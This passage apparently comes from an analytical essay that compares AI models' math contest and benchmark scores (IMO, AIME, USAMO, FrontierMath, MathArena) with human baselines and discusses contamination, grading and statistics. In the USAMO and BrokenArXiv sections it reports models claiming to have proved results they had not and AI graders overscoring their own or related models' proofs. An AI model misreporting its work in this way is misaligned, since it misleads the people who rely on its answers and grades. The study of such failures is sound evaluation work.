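The UK's 2024 results give a rough idea of how much taking the best of several answers can raise a score. The six team members averaged 27 points, a silver-medal score. Taking the best of their six answers to each problem gives 37 points, and only four students in the contest scored more than 35 that year. This is an upper limit, since the team would have to recognise its best answer every time. Answers from six runs of one model are probably more alike than answers from six people, so the model would gain less.

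The objection weakens the comparison with an individual student, but the proofs are still complete. In 2025 the systems had to write full proofs for five new problems, and graders marked them on the contest's scale. Choosing among many attempts helps only if at least one is right and the system can identify it. When MathArena let public models choose among many drafts of a proof, the models still fell far short of gold. OpenAI's model submitted nothing for Problem 6, and Alexander Wei, who led the work, said it "knew" that it had no correct solution.

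Generous test conditions can't fully explain the result either, since most school students would presumably still score close to zero with a week, a library and five collaborators. A system's 35 points are therefore strong evidence that it can solve olympiad problems, but only weak evidence that it is as good as the students who placed 27th.

### 2026: perfect scores from several systems

The 2026 contest took place in Shanghai in July. Within about a week, two Chinese companies announced perfect scores, Huawei for its system Celia and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote) for its model dots-note-3.0. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credits RedNote with the first perfect score by an AI. RedNote itself claimed only that no large language model had previously achieved a perfect score under the IMO's official judging process.

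The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, an AFP report, says that, according to Xiaohongshu, companies received the problems only after the students had finished, had to submit within a set time, and could not intervene while the model worked. Xiaohongshu says it then sent its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. If this is accurate, the organisers controlled the release, the deadline and the marking, which addresses several of the complaints from 2025. But the account comes from the company. The closing notice from the IMO (2026) does not mention AI results, but this omission is only weak evidence against the account, because the president's confirmation in 2025 also reached the public through Google's announcement.

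The investor Deedy Das gave the same problems to four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored 42 points. Cline tested eight models and published their costs. Each model was given a problem and told to submit its strongest complete solution, with no tools except one for submitting it. Two AI models graded the proofs without being told which model had written them, and a third settled disagreements.

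| Model | Best score | Problems with full marks | Medal level | Cost of best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 6 | Gold | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | 5 | Gold | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | 4 | Gold | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | 3 | Gold | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 3 | Gold | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 30 | 3 | Gold | $1.07 |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | 3 | Bronze | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 16 | 1 | Bronze | $0.23 |

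Cline reported that DeepSeek V4 Flash won gold for 12 cents. That price covers only the best run, although the company ran every model several times and kept the best score on each problem. It also repaired faults in its harness after seeing the first results. Such repairs are reasonable if the aim is to find out what the models can do, but a student can't retake the exam because of faulty equipment.

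DeepSeek V4 Flash's 12-cent gold also depended on partial credit. DeepSeek and GLM 5.2 both solved three problems completely. GLM got no points on the other three and won bronze, while DeepSeek got nine points for incomplete work on them and finished one point above the gold cutoff. Students also win medals with partial credit, but AI graders awarded DeepSeek's nine points, and a stricter grader who gave two fewer would have reduced the medal to silver.

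Kimi K3 scored 42 in Das's test but 35 in Cline's, on the same six problems. The higher score ties for first place, while the lower one ranks 14th at best, because the IMO table has a student with 37 points in 13th. Cline warns that small prompt changes, retries and problems with the companies hosting a model can shift the scores.

### What is left to measure

Seven students and several AI systems now share the maximum score of 42, and the contest can't separate them, because a system that solves every problem easily scores the same as one that barely finishes each proof. In Cline's test, GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Fable 5 by one point, on Problem 3, so the contest is saturated for the best systems. It still separates weaker models, which scored from 16 to 35 in the same test. Cost or time could distinguish systems with perfect scores if developers reported these measures in the same way.

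IMO problems are also a poor guide to research. The organisers choose problems that have known solutions and that a talented teenager can solve in a few hours. Riehl contrasts the nine-hour exam with research problems that may take nine years. She also quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, who recalled arriving at Cambridge as an undergraduate with an IMO gold medal and being "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there".

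Buzzard's experience applies only partly to AI, because a language model has absorbed much of the research literature in training and a new undergraduate has not. Riehl found in 2025 that this reading was not enough. Every model she asked made the same subtle mistake about an advanced topic in category theory, her own field. Those models are now old, and by the time students met in Shanghai, an OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. That result is direct evidence of research ability, which a perfect IMO score could not have provided.

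## MathArena: the top 1 per cent of entrants and leaked contest problems

A model released after a contest may have been trained on the solutions. MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tries to avoid this contamination by testing models on contests as soon as they have taken place.

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports results for more than 50 models on seven contests with 162 problems in total. Each model attempts every problem four times, with the settings its developer recommends, and its score is the average over those attempts. This estimates pass@1, so solving a problem once in four attempts earns a quarter of the credit. For short-answer contests, a program compares the answers with the key, an AI model checks them again, and staff review any disagreement. For proofs, two people independently mark each anonymised solution.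 The project publishes the models' solutions, and its leaderboard flags every model released after the contest.

Faults in a harness can also make a model look weaker than it is. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the same project, gives several examples. On Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems, one DeepSeek model's score rose from 25% to 50% when MathArena raised the limit on tool calls from 20 to 200. Gemini 3 Flash did markedly better without the phrase "think step by step" in its prompt. MathArena now tries to reproduce a developer's own scores before publishing any, and investigates the differences.

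MathArena's test on the 2025 Putnam exam came closer to a real entry than those of Nous Research and Axiom Math. The Putnam organisers supplied the problems at the time of the exam and had their own graders mark six sets of AI solutions by the same rubrics as the students' work. The graders knew that the solutions came from AI, but not from which model. A DeepSeek model in a harness built for proofs scored 86%, or about 103 points, which would have placed it among the top three students. Nomos 1's score of 87 points, by contrast, depends on an unofficial grader.

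### Rebuilding the "top 1%"

Balunovic and colleagues wrote that the best models of 2025, GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4, outperformed the top 1% of human participants. The claim is based on two short-answer contests from February 2025, the AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The other two contests in the same table have no human figures. The last two rows below show older models that the claim does not cover.

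| | Out before the contests? | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of participants | | 84.4% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5 | No | 95.0% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | No | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| Grok 4 | No | 90.8% | 92.5% |
| o3-mini (high) | Yes | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| o1 (medium) | Yes | 81.7% | 48.3% |

The AIME has two papers of 15 problems each. The second is for students who could not sit the first, so each student answers 15 problems, while the models answered all 30. The human figure of 84.4% would be 12.66 out of 15, which no student can score, so it must be some kind of average or interpolation. If it is the average score of the top 1%, a model above it beats a typical member of that group. If it is the lowest score in the group, a model above it only places within the top 1%, and many of those students may have done better. Neither reading would mean that the models beat everyone in the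 top 1%.

The top 1% is a much higher bar on the AIME than on the Putnam, where the median student scores 2 points out of 120. The AIME is by invitation, and its entrants are strong students who hope to qualify for the national olympiad.

A bigger problem is that all three models in the claim came out months after both contests, when the problems were already public, so by MathArena's own standard the comparison risks contamination. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, gives a cleaner test. It scored slightly above the human figure on both contests, but the 95% confidence intervals are 86.7 ± 6.1 and 67.5 ± 8.4, so the result is best described as a tie. A tie was still remarkable in early 2025, and it is better supported than the claim about GPT-5 and Grok.

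These intervals use the textbook formula and count all 120 answers separately (30 problems, four attempts at each). In simulations for *Beyond Benchmarks*, such intervals contained the true value 96% of the time, compared with 99% for Wilson's interval. The simulations repeated the test on the same questions, which suits a comparison with students who took the same test, so this result doesn't contradict the advice to prefer Wilson's interval. The textbook intervals are too narrow for claims about new problems, because four answers to the same question are not independent evidence.

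Some of the gap between models and students comes from carefulness more than insight. *AI did well on the 2025 AIME* (2025), a problem-by-problem blog post on the first paper, describes a question whose solutions form two groups of 51 and 67 number pairs. The pair (0, 0) is in both groups, so the correct answer is 117. Some students answered 118 and lost all the credit for a problem they had essentially solved. The leading models got it right every time, although they made careless mistakes elsewhere.

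### Measuring contamination with students' scores

A model that scores higher on the 2024 contest than on the 2025 one may have been trained on the 2024 problems, or the 2025 contest may be harder. Balunovic and colleagues use students' results to distinguish these explanations. They compare students' scores in the two years at various percentiles, which gives a curve that converts a 2025 score into the score that equally strong students got in 2024.

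Suppose students at some percentile scored 60% in 2025 and 65% in 2024. A model that scores 60% on the 2025 paper should then score about 65% on the 2024 paper. If it scores 80%, the obvious explanation for the extra 15 points is that the 2024 problems were in its training data.

On the AIME, most models scored 10 to 20 percentage points above the curve, or one and a half to three extra problems on a 15-problem paper. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, exceeded its expected score by nearly 60%. The excess was much smaller on the HMMT, which is less well known and so less likely to be in training data.

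An excess of 10 to 20 points could make a model whose real level was 70% appear to reach the top 1% of entrants. It is also about as large as the whole range from GPT-5 to the weakest of the dozen models in MathArena's main table.

The test assumes that a contest that is harder for students is harder for models to the same degree, which may not be true. Across MathArena's short-answer contests, models averaged 69% on number theory and 49% on combinatorics, so an extra counting problem or two could lower their scores more than the students'. But a different mix of topics would affect all the models, so it probably doesn't explain why one model is so far above the rest. The small excess on the HMMT is also evidence against the idea that models simply find newer contests harder.

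Chance can also produce a gap between scores on two papers. For a model that scores around 50%, the interval is about ± 9 points on each paper and about ± 13 points on the difference between them. An excess of 10 points is therefore weak evidence that a particular model benefited from leaked problems. Most models fell on the same side of the curve, which is stronger evidence, although their results are not independent because they all took the same two papers. The test also loses power near the maximum, because a model with an expected score of 92% can exceed it by only eight points.

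A high excess doesn't prove that a model memorised the answers either. Developers may have tried several versions of a model and released the one that did best on AIME 2024, which would raise its score on that exam even if no version had been trained on the problems. Balunovic and colleagues also count this kind of selection as contamination.

The blog post on the 2025 AIME concluded, more reassuringly, that the models' results were in line with those for 2024. It appeared about a week after the first exam paper, so it covered only half of the problems, and it compared scores without adjusting for difficulty. Equal scores rule out contamination only if the two years' exams were equally hard. The comparison with students is better evidence, but it estimates the gain for a typical model, not for each one.

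### New problems that were already online

A model tested on the day of a contest cannot have seen the official problems, but contest organisers sometimes set problems that resemble older ones. Balunovic and colleagues looked for such cases using Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web. It found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME problems and one of the 30 HMMT problems.

Problem 1 of the AIME amounts to asking for which number bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7, where b is the base, and somebody had already asked this on the question-and-answer site Quora. The problem is easy even for someone who hasn't seen the Quora post. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56, leaving few values to check. For Problem 6, the search found a tutoring website with a question about an isosceles trapezoid around a circle, with a radius of 10 cm and an area of 510 square centimetres. The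 contest problem used the same figure with different numbers.

Most of the eight were among the easier problems, and the researchers concluded that they did not affect the overall results. A worst-case calculation supports this. GPT-5 solved an average of 28.5 of the 30 problems, or 95%. If it solved all eight similar problems, excluding them would leave 20.5 out of 22, or 93%. Eight is only a minimum, because the search tool may have missed other similar problems.

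### When earlier exposure is unfair

People also train on past contest problems, so a comparison isn't unfair just because a model has read a lot of mathematics. Its fairness depends on how close that material was to the test.

Comparing a model's score with human scores is unfair if the training data contains an exact copy of the problem. Students also practise on past papers, but nobody ranks them by their scores on those papers. The students who took AIME 2024 were seeing the problems for the first time, while most of the models tested on it later had probably seen them in training. Even a problem considered open can have a solution in the training data, if somebody published one that the experts have forgotten.

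Near copies, such as the trapezoid question, are harder to judge. A student who has seen one before still gets the marks. But a model may have been trained on most of the web's public forums, and so have seen far more near copies than any student. Its score then accurately records how it did on the exam, but is weaker evidence of how it would do on unfamiliar problems. Keeping problems secret, as FrontierMath does, guards against exact copies but not near copies. The best remedy is to search for near copies and report the score with and without them.

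Knowing a standard method does not give a model an unfair advantage. Problem 5 of the first 2025 paper relies on the rule that a number is divisible by 11 when the alternating sum of its digits is, and students prepare for the AIME by learning such rules. General skill that a model has picked up from textbooks and papers is also fair, because students gain skill by studying too. Models need to read vastly more than students to reach the same level, which matters when comparing how well each learns, but not when comparing which problems each can solve.

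### Final answers and full proofs

Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, and graders don't look at the reasoning. The USAMO is a proof contest, which MAA's *USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) Winners* describes as invite-only, for students who have excelled in the AIME and an earlier round.

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) began testing models on the 2025 USAMO within hours of the problems' release. They eventually ran 11 models four times on each of the six problems. The four expert markers had all been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one. They wrote their own marking schemes because the USAMO doesn't publish any, and two of them marked each solution. The table compares some of the results with the same models' AIME scores, at the highest setting MathArena tested.

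| Model | AIME 2025, final answers | USAMO 2025, proofs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 89% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 25% |
| o3 | 89% | 22% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 70% | 5% |
| QwQ | 66% | 3% |
| o3-mini | 87% | 2% |

Seven of the 11 models scored below 5%, while the median student scored 36%. The o3-mini model that had tied with the top 1% on the AIME got less than one point out of 42. Most of the better models in the table were released after the exam. Petrov and colleagues count Gemini 2.5 Pro as available beforehand, but *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the best model from before the exam scored just under 5%.

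The gap has two causes, and the test can't fully separate them. USAMO problems are harder than AIME problems, and the students who sit the USAMO have already done well on the AIME. Several models tried the same wrong approach in all four attempts, which suggests that they would have failed whatever the format. But the graders also found errors that a short-answer contest would never have exposed. Models checked a few small cases, noticed a pattern and asserted that it always held, which can earn full marks on the AIME. In an extreme case described in the blog post on the AIME, o1 once got the right answer to Problem 14 with completely wrong reasoning.

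Students usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed that they had, though o3 twice admitted failure on Problem 2. AI graders were not much better at spotting the errors. o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while human experts gave them 0.9. o4-mini's marks were closer to the experts', but it overscored OpenAI's models by 41% relative to the other models.

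A year later, models could write the proofs. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the March 2026 USAMO, or about 41 of 42 points. It was released in April, after the exam, but GPT-5.4, released in March, had already scored 95%. An easier exam might explain a few points of the increase since 2025, but not a rise from under 5% to 95%.

MathArena had changed its grading by then. Three AI models marked each solution and discussed large disagreements, and the lowest mark counted. People then reviewed every solution but changed the marks very little. Gemini 3.1 Pro's total, for example, rose from 73.8% to 74.4%. Some of this agreement may come from anchoring, because the reviewers could read the AI graders' explanations. On the two geometry problems, they mostly relied on the AI graders to find the errors. The panel was still clearly better than a single grader, since Gemini alone would have given its own proofs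 85.7%.

High scores on final answers still don't guarantee good proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 had a nearly perfect score on the 2026 AIME but got only 47% on the USAMO, while GPT-5.5 scored 97% or more on both.

### Problems from new research papers

The short-answer contests can no longer separate the best models. On the 2026 AIME, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both score 100% in the MathArena results that *TCSAlgBench* (2026) compiled in September. For a harder test, Apex, MathArena collected 2025 contest problems that four leading models had failed in every attempt. Late in the process it had 24, but closer checking found faults in half of them. Choosing problems that no model can solve also selects for problems that are unsolvable as written. GPT-5.5 scores 80% on the remaining 12.

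Since contests are running out, MathArena now takes problems from arXiv, the website where mathematicians post new papers. For its ArXivMath test, an AI model turns the abstracts of recent papers into questions with a definite answer, about 200 a month. Automatic checks add necessary conditions that an abstract left out, and remove questions that don't make sense without the paper or whose answer could be guessed from earlier work. They also remove papers that mention using AI and papers by people with no record in the field. About 30 questions remain after human review. Models can't use web search, because the answers are online.

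GPT-5.5 scored 74% on the questions from January to April 2026 and 84% on the June set, which is based on papers published after the model's release. Contamination would have produced the opposite pattern, but the June questions may have been easier. No students or mathematicians have taken either set, so the scores can't be adjusted using the method that worked for the AIME or converted to a percentile. The website LLM Reference lists a score of 91% for Claude Opus 5 on the June set.

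A second test, BrokenArXiv, checks for the false claims of success that Petrov and colleagues noticed. The model is told to prove a theorem from a new paper that has been altered to make it false. It gets full credit if it disputes the statement or admits that it has no proof. GPT-5.5 scored 72%, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 4.5%. The wording of the request also matters. On the March questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 14% when told to prove the false statements, but it identified 61% of them as false when asked to decide whether they were true. Random guessing would get 50%, so the model often couldn't tell that a statement was false, but it also accepted many statements that it was able to reject.

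Proofs of research results remain much harder for models than final answers. In ArXivLean, which asks for Lean proofs of 41 statements from new papers, GPT-5.5 proved seven. Part of the difficulty is Lean itself, since a single problem may need thousands of lines of code. But scores were also low on *TCSAlgBench*, a set of research-level problems in theoretical computer science. Over five runs, with up to ten rounds of checking and discussion in each, GPT-5.5 proved 18% of the results and Claude Opus 4.8 proved 4.5%. The 18% is not directly comparable with the 84% on ArXivMath, because the subject and scoring differ, but a reader who saw only the 84% would greatly overestimate how often the model could prove a new theorem.

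## FrontierMath's human competition: one model against eight teams

Unlike a math contest, FrontierMath had no human results to compare with a model's score, because its problems are secret and nobody had taken it as a test. So in 2025 Epoch AI held a competition at MIT in which people attempted some of the problems. Elliot Glazer, the benchmark's lead mathematician, said beforehand that the competition would establish "a sort of human baseline".

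About forty people competed in eight teams of four or five. Entrants needed evidence of exceptional mathematical ability, such as a PhD or, for undergraduates, a very strong competition record. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. Teams could search the internet and write programs in any language, but they could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team.

Seven of the problems were "general" ones that a strong undergraduate could understand, worth one point each. (Epoch AI dropped an eighth because its author was among the contestants.) The other sixteen were "advanced" problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, worth two points each. A team also got a bonus point for each of the four fields in which it solved an advanced problem, and another for solving a general problem, so the maximum was 44 points. The top three places earned $1,000,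 $800 and $400, and the other participants received $150 each.

Their opponent was OpenAI's o4-mini at its medium setting, then the leading system on FrontierMath. It made one attempt at each problem.

### Three human scores from the same results

Epoch AI reported the share of problems solved, not contest points. o4-mini solved 22% of the problems, compared with 19% for the average team and 35% for the eight teams combined, counting a problem as solved if at least one team solved it.

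| | Share of the 23 problems | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | about 4.4 |
| o4-mini, one attempt | 22% | 5 |
| Team at the top of the usual range | 26% | 6 |
| All eight teams combined | 35% | 8 |

These differences are small. If o4-mini had missed one more problem, it would have scored 17% and finished below the average team. The 95% Wilson interval for 5 correct answers out of 23 is 10% to 42%, which includes every human score in the table. Epoch AI judged the model to be roughly on par with the average team, and the data don't support a stronger claim.

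The average is also an average over teams, and a single participant would presumably have solved fewer problems than a group of five that could divide up the work. Matching such a team was a considerable achievement for a model in 2025. No single team achieved the combined score, which Epoch AI compiled afterwards by counting every problem that at least one team had solved.

### Why the teams' solutions overlapped

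If every team had a 19% chance of solving each problem, independently of the other teams, all eight would fail on a given problem with probability 0.81^8, or about 0.19. Together they would solve about 81% of the problems, or 19 of the 23, but they solved only eight. The teams gave about 35 correct answers in total, so on average more than four teams solved each of those eight problems.

The obvious explanation is that the problems differed greatly in difficulty. If every team had a 55% chance on eight of the problems and no chance on the other fifteen, the average would still be 19%, and the combined score would almost certainly be 35%. The real chances can't have been that uniform, but a similar split between easier and harder problems would fit the results.

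Epoch AI's ratings of how much background each problem needs support the same conclusion. Eight of the 23 problems needed undergraduate knowledge at most. On these, o4-mini solved about half, the average team did about as well, and the teams combined solved 75%. Subtracting these results from the totals shows that the model solved only one of the other fifteen problems and the eight teams together solved two. Although 70% of the competition was nominally research-level, it mostly compared people and a model on problems that an undergraduate had the background to attempt.

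### Eight attempts against one

The combined human score resembles pass@8, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the eight teams solved it. o4-mini's score was pass@1. A matching test would have run o4-mini eight times and counted every problem it solved at least once.

Repeated attempts help models too, but much less than they would if the attempts were independent. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 29% of the private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 in one attempt, 43% in eight and 46% in 32. If attempts were independent and the model had an equal chance on every problem, it would have solved 94% in eight. Twenty runs of o4-mini solved 33%, compared with 19% in Epoch AI's standard evaluation.

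GPT-5's score rose by about half with eight attempts. If o4-mini's score on the competition problems had risen by the same proportion, it would have reached about 33%, nearly level with the combined teams' 35%. This is only a rough guide, since the model and problems differ, but it suggests that most of the gap between 22% and 35% came from comparing one attempt with eight.

However, combining the teams also made up for gaps in their expertise, since none had specialists in all four advanced fields. If a team without a topologist fails on a topology problem and a team with one succeeds, the second team's success owes more to expertise than to luck. The combined score reflects both extra attempts and extra expertise, and the published figures don't separate the two. Epoch AI concluded that human performance on the competition was probably between the average and combined scores, at around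 20 to 30%.

### The adjustment to the full benchmark

To estimate how people would do on all of FrontierMath, Epoch AI had to account for a difference in difficulty. At the time, the benchmark had three tiers, roughly at undergraduate, graduate and research level.

| | Competition | Full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 17% | 20% |
| Tier 2 | 13% | 40% |
| Tier 3 | 70% | 40% |

Epoch AI calculated the success rate in each tier and weighted the three rates by the benchmark's mix:

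adjusted score = 0.2 × (Tier 1 rate) + 0.4 × (Tier 2 rate) + 0.4 × (Tier 3 rate)

This raised the average team's score from 19% to about 30%, and the combined teams' score from 35% to 52%. Epoch AI therefore suggested a human baseline of 30 to 50% for the full benchmark.

Because o4-mini had taken the full benchmark, its score there can be used to check the method. The formula predicts about 37%, but the model scored 19%. Epoch AI reported this mismatch and doubted that the adjustment was sound. It suspected that the competition's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems were easy for their tiers, which would mean the formula gives far too much credit for solving them.

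The small number of problems makes this worse. The competition had four problems from Tier 1, three from Tier 2 and sixteen from Tier 3. Tier 2 carries 40% of the weight, so each of its three problems is worth 13 percentage points. Only one way of dividing o4-mini's five solutions among the tiers gives 37%, namely one in Tier 1, two in Tier 2 and two in Tier 3:

0.2 × 1/4 + 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 2/16 = 0.05 + 0.27 + 0.05 = 0.37

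Two Tier 2 problems account for 27 of the 37 points. If one of them had gone unsolved, the prediction would have been 23%, close to the actual figure.

A crude adjustment is to shrink the human figures by the same factor as the model's, 19/37, which lowers the baselines to about 15% for the average team and 27% for the teams combined. This assumes that the easy problems raised human and model scores by the same proportion, which nobody has tested, so the adjusted figures are no more trustworthy than the originals. GPT-5's 29% in October 2025 is just below the published range of 30 to 50% but above both adjusted figures, so whether it counts as slightly worse than people or better than all eight teams combined depends on which baselines are used.

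### Who took part, and on what terms

Most teams were split about evenly between undergraduates and subject-matter experts. An expert either had a graduate degree in the field or was working towards a PhD in it. Most participants came from the Boston area, which according to Epoch AI has few specialists in analysis. The event is weak evidence of how a panel of established researchers, each working in their own field, would have scored on the advanced problems.

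The choice of problems helped the human teams. Epoch AI wanted to compare reasoning rather than breadth of knowledge, so it picked problems that needed less background or suited the participants' knowledge. A language model has read widely in every field that FrontierMath covers, and no mathematician knows them all. Epoch AI thought it very likely that AI systems were already superhuman on the full benchmark if this advantage counted. It also wrote that they were not yet unambiguously superhuman at FrontierMath, but there it was trying to leave the advantage out.

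Whether to leave out background knowledge depends on the purpose of the comparison. A mathematician choosing a tool cares only about whether it solves the problem. Someone who wants to know how well a model reasons has reason to prefer the selected problems, but reasoning can never be fully separated from knowledge, since knowing the right theorem can replace a long argument. Internet access somewhat narrows the gap in knowledge, for models as well as people. In Epoch AI's October 2025 collection of FrontierMath runs, ChatGPT Agent was the only system with web search, and it solved 14 problems that no other run had solved.

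The time limit probably hurt the human teams most. A team of five had 22.5 person-hours for 23 problems, or just under an hour per problem if its members worked separately and never checked one another's work. Participants who answered a survey said they had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while a typical FrontierMath problem takes even a specialist several hours. Epoch AI thought people might do substantially better with more time, and pointed to research on machine-learning tasks in which human results kept improving after AI results had levelled off.

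*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites Firestone's distinction between performance, which is what a test records, and competence, the underlying ability. Performance may not reflect competence when people and machines are given the same task in different ways. The MIT scores record how teams performed in 4.5 hours, so they are a fair comparison of speed but a poor measure of which problems the participants were capable of solving.

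The contest's scoring may have lowered the percentages further. A team that wanted to win had good reason to spend time on the advanced problems, which were worth double, and to work across fields for the bonus points. Epoch AI's percentages weight all problems equally, so a team trying to maximise its percentage would have done the easy ones first. Some answers may also have been marked against a faulty key, since Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 in June 2026 and removed five others.

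### The problem-writing meeting in Berkeley

A different event in the same year attracted far more attention. On 17 and 18 May 2025, thirty mathematicians met in Berkeley, California, to finish FrontierMath's hardest tier, which Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* describes as a set of research-level problems "resistant to foreseeable AI". They worked in groups of six, trying to write problems that they could solve but o4-mini could not. An author earned $7,500 for each problem the model failed to solve, and the participants had found ten by the end of the weekend.

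Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* presented the meeting as a showdown between mathematicians and AI. Ken Ono, a number theorist who was one of the judges and a freelance consultant for Epoch AI, said that colleagues had described models like o4-mini as "approaching mathematical genius". He had given o4-mini what he considered a good PhD-level problem, one that experts would recognise as an open question, and it produced a correct solution in about ten minutes. Live Science ran the story under a headline saying that AI had "outsmarted" thirty of the world's top mathematicians.

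None of this is a human baseline, because the mathematicians never took a test. They wrote questions they already had answers to, each in a field of their own choosing, and could keep revising a question until the model failed. They would beat o4-mini ten to nil on the ten problems it failed to solve, but that score is as meaningless as the headline. Scoring the model's performance that weekend would require knowing how many serious problems it attempted, and the article gives only the number it failed to solve.

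Ono's story is still good evidence that o4-mini could solve at least one hard problem in number theory quickly, but not of how often it could do so. The model had just outdone him, so he was probably describing its most impressive answer of the day rather than a typical one. Ono also said that models were already outperforming most of the best graduate students. The MIT competition is the nearest thing to a test of that claim, and there o4-mini did about as well as teams that included graduate students. He may well have been right about a single student faced with problems from several fields.

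### What evaluators should report

Most published advice on human baselines concerns documentation. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading AI benchmarks, gives a benchmark full marks for documenting human performance if it reports the result, explains how its makers measured it, and says whether the people were average or expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also asks evaluators to report the statistical uncertainty in the human score, and to justify any other reference point they use in its place. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), which deals with language tests, asks evaluators to publish individual human scores and state how they combined them, so that others can recalculate the result or look at the best and worst performers.

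The MIT competition did well by these standards. Epoch AI described the recruitment, rules and payments, gave both the average and the combined score, published the results in a spreadsheet, and reported that its own adjustment had failed a check. The main omission was an uncertainty interval around the scores.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, answer format and tools, which is sensible for any subject. Its advice about whom to test is harder to apply to research mathematics. It recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits a study of general human abilities. But on FrontierMath such a sample would score close to zero, so beating it would mean nothing. A baseline for research mathematics has to come from mathematicians, and whoever sets it has to decide whether it should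 represent one specialist, a mixed team or the whole profession.

Carefully documented details can also get lost when others reuse a number. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* places groups of people on the same capability scale as AI models. It enters the 35% from MIT as the score of a "Committee of Domain Experts". But about half of the participants were undergraduates, and no committee scored 35%. The Lab defines a committee's score as a majority vote or an average over teams, so the entry should have been 19%.

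The substitution matters because the committee's place on the scale depends on only two results, this one and one from a finance benchmark. The Lab puts the committee at 2.97, slightly above GPT-5 at 2.81. GPT-5 scored 29% on FrontierMath, below the 35% used for the committee but well above the average team's 19%, so using the average might have reversed the order. The Lab warns that its human data is sparse. It also cites a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, who found that existing human baselines were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support comparisons with AI.

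### Newer baselines

The closest successor to the MIT competition comes from South Korea. In *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 79 problems to five teams of five people, who again had 4.5 hours and could use any tools except AI. Participants received $340 each. Together, the teams solved 40 problems (50.6%), while Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 48 (60.8%) in a single attempt at each. No other model beat the combined teams, but several beat the best single team, which solved 30.

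This is a clearer win for AI than any result at MIT, because one attempt by the model outscored the combined successes of five teams. If anything, the filtering favoured people, because most of the hardest problems entered the benchmark only after several large open models had failed to solve them, while nobody had removed problems that people found easy.

It isn't a baseline for research-level problems, however. Only 30 of the 79 problems came from the benchmark's hardest part, and the teams had even less time per problem than those at MIT, about 17 person-minutes. The best team attempted only 38 problems and got 30 right, so it missed far more problems for lack of time than through mistakes. Another team attempted 44 and got 25 right.

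A team of five researchers with PhDs scored lower than the best two undergraduate teams, whose members had trained for olympiads. Son and colleagues attribute this to the format, because a short session with problems from many fields rewards finding solutions quickly and gives specialists little chance to use deep knowledge of one field. They also found that people tended to skip long problems with heavy notation even when these were not especially difficult, while the models' effort varied little with problem length. Recruiting better-qualified people therefore does not guarantee a higher baseline unless the test lets them use what they know.

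Newer benchmarks with problems closer to research often have no human scores. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 questions from 49 mathematicians, collected mostly at a three-day workshop much like the Berkeley meeting, except that contributors were not paid. The benchmark includes only questions that at most three of five leading models answered correctly. In May 2026 the best model solved 44 in one attempt, and in September the best solved 91 using web search and code. No mathematician attempted the whole set under stated conditions. Each question's author could solve it, but that doesn't show how mathematicians in general would score.

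The Leipzig results also show that a model, like a group of people, can be scored in several ways. GPT-5.5 solved 44 questions in its single attempt in May. In a later test with 20 attempts per question, 52% of its attempts were correct. It solved 75 questions at least once, including 27 that it solved every time, and never solved the other 25. Any of these numbers could be compared with a human baseline, but only the 44 questions and the 52% resemble what a person does in one sitting.

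No human baseline seems to exist for the research-level problems on which models now score above 90%. A good one would need specialists in every field covered, several days of their time, and problems they had not seen. Even then, it might not stay useful for long. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests instead using open problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Evaluators then don't need to recruit anyone for a baseline, because a single correct solution is more than people have managed.

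## FrontierMath's scores from 2024 to 2026: access, wrong answer keys and saturation

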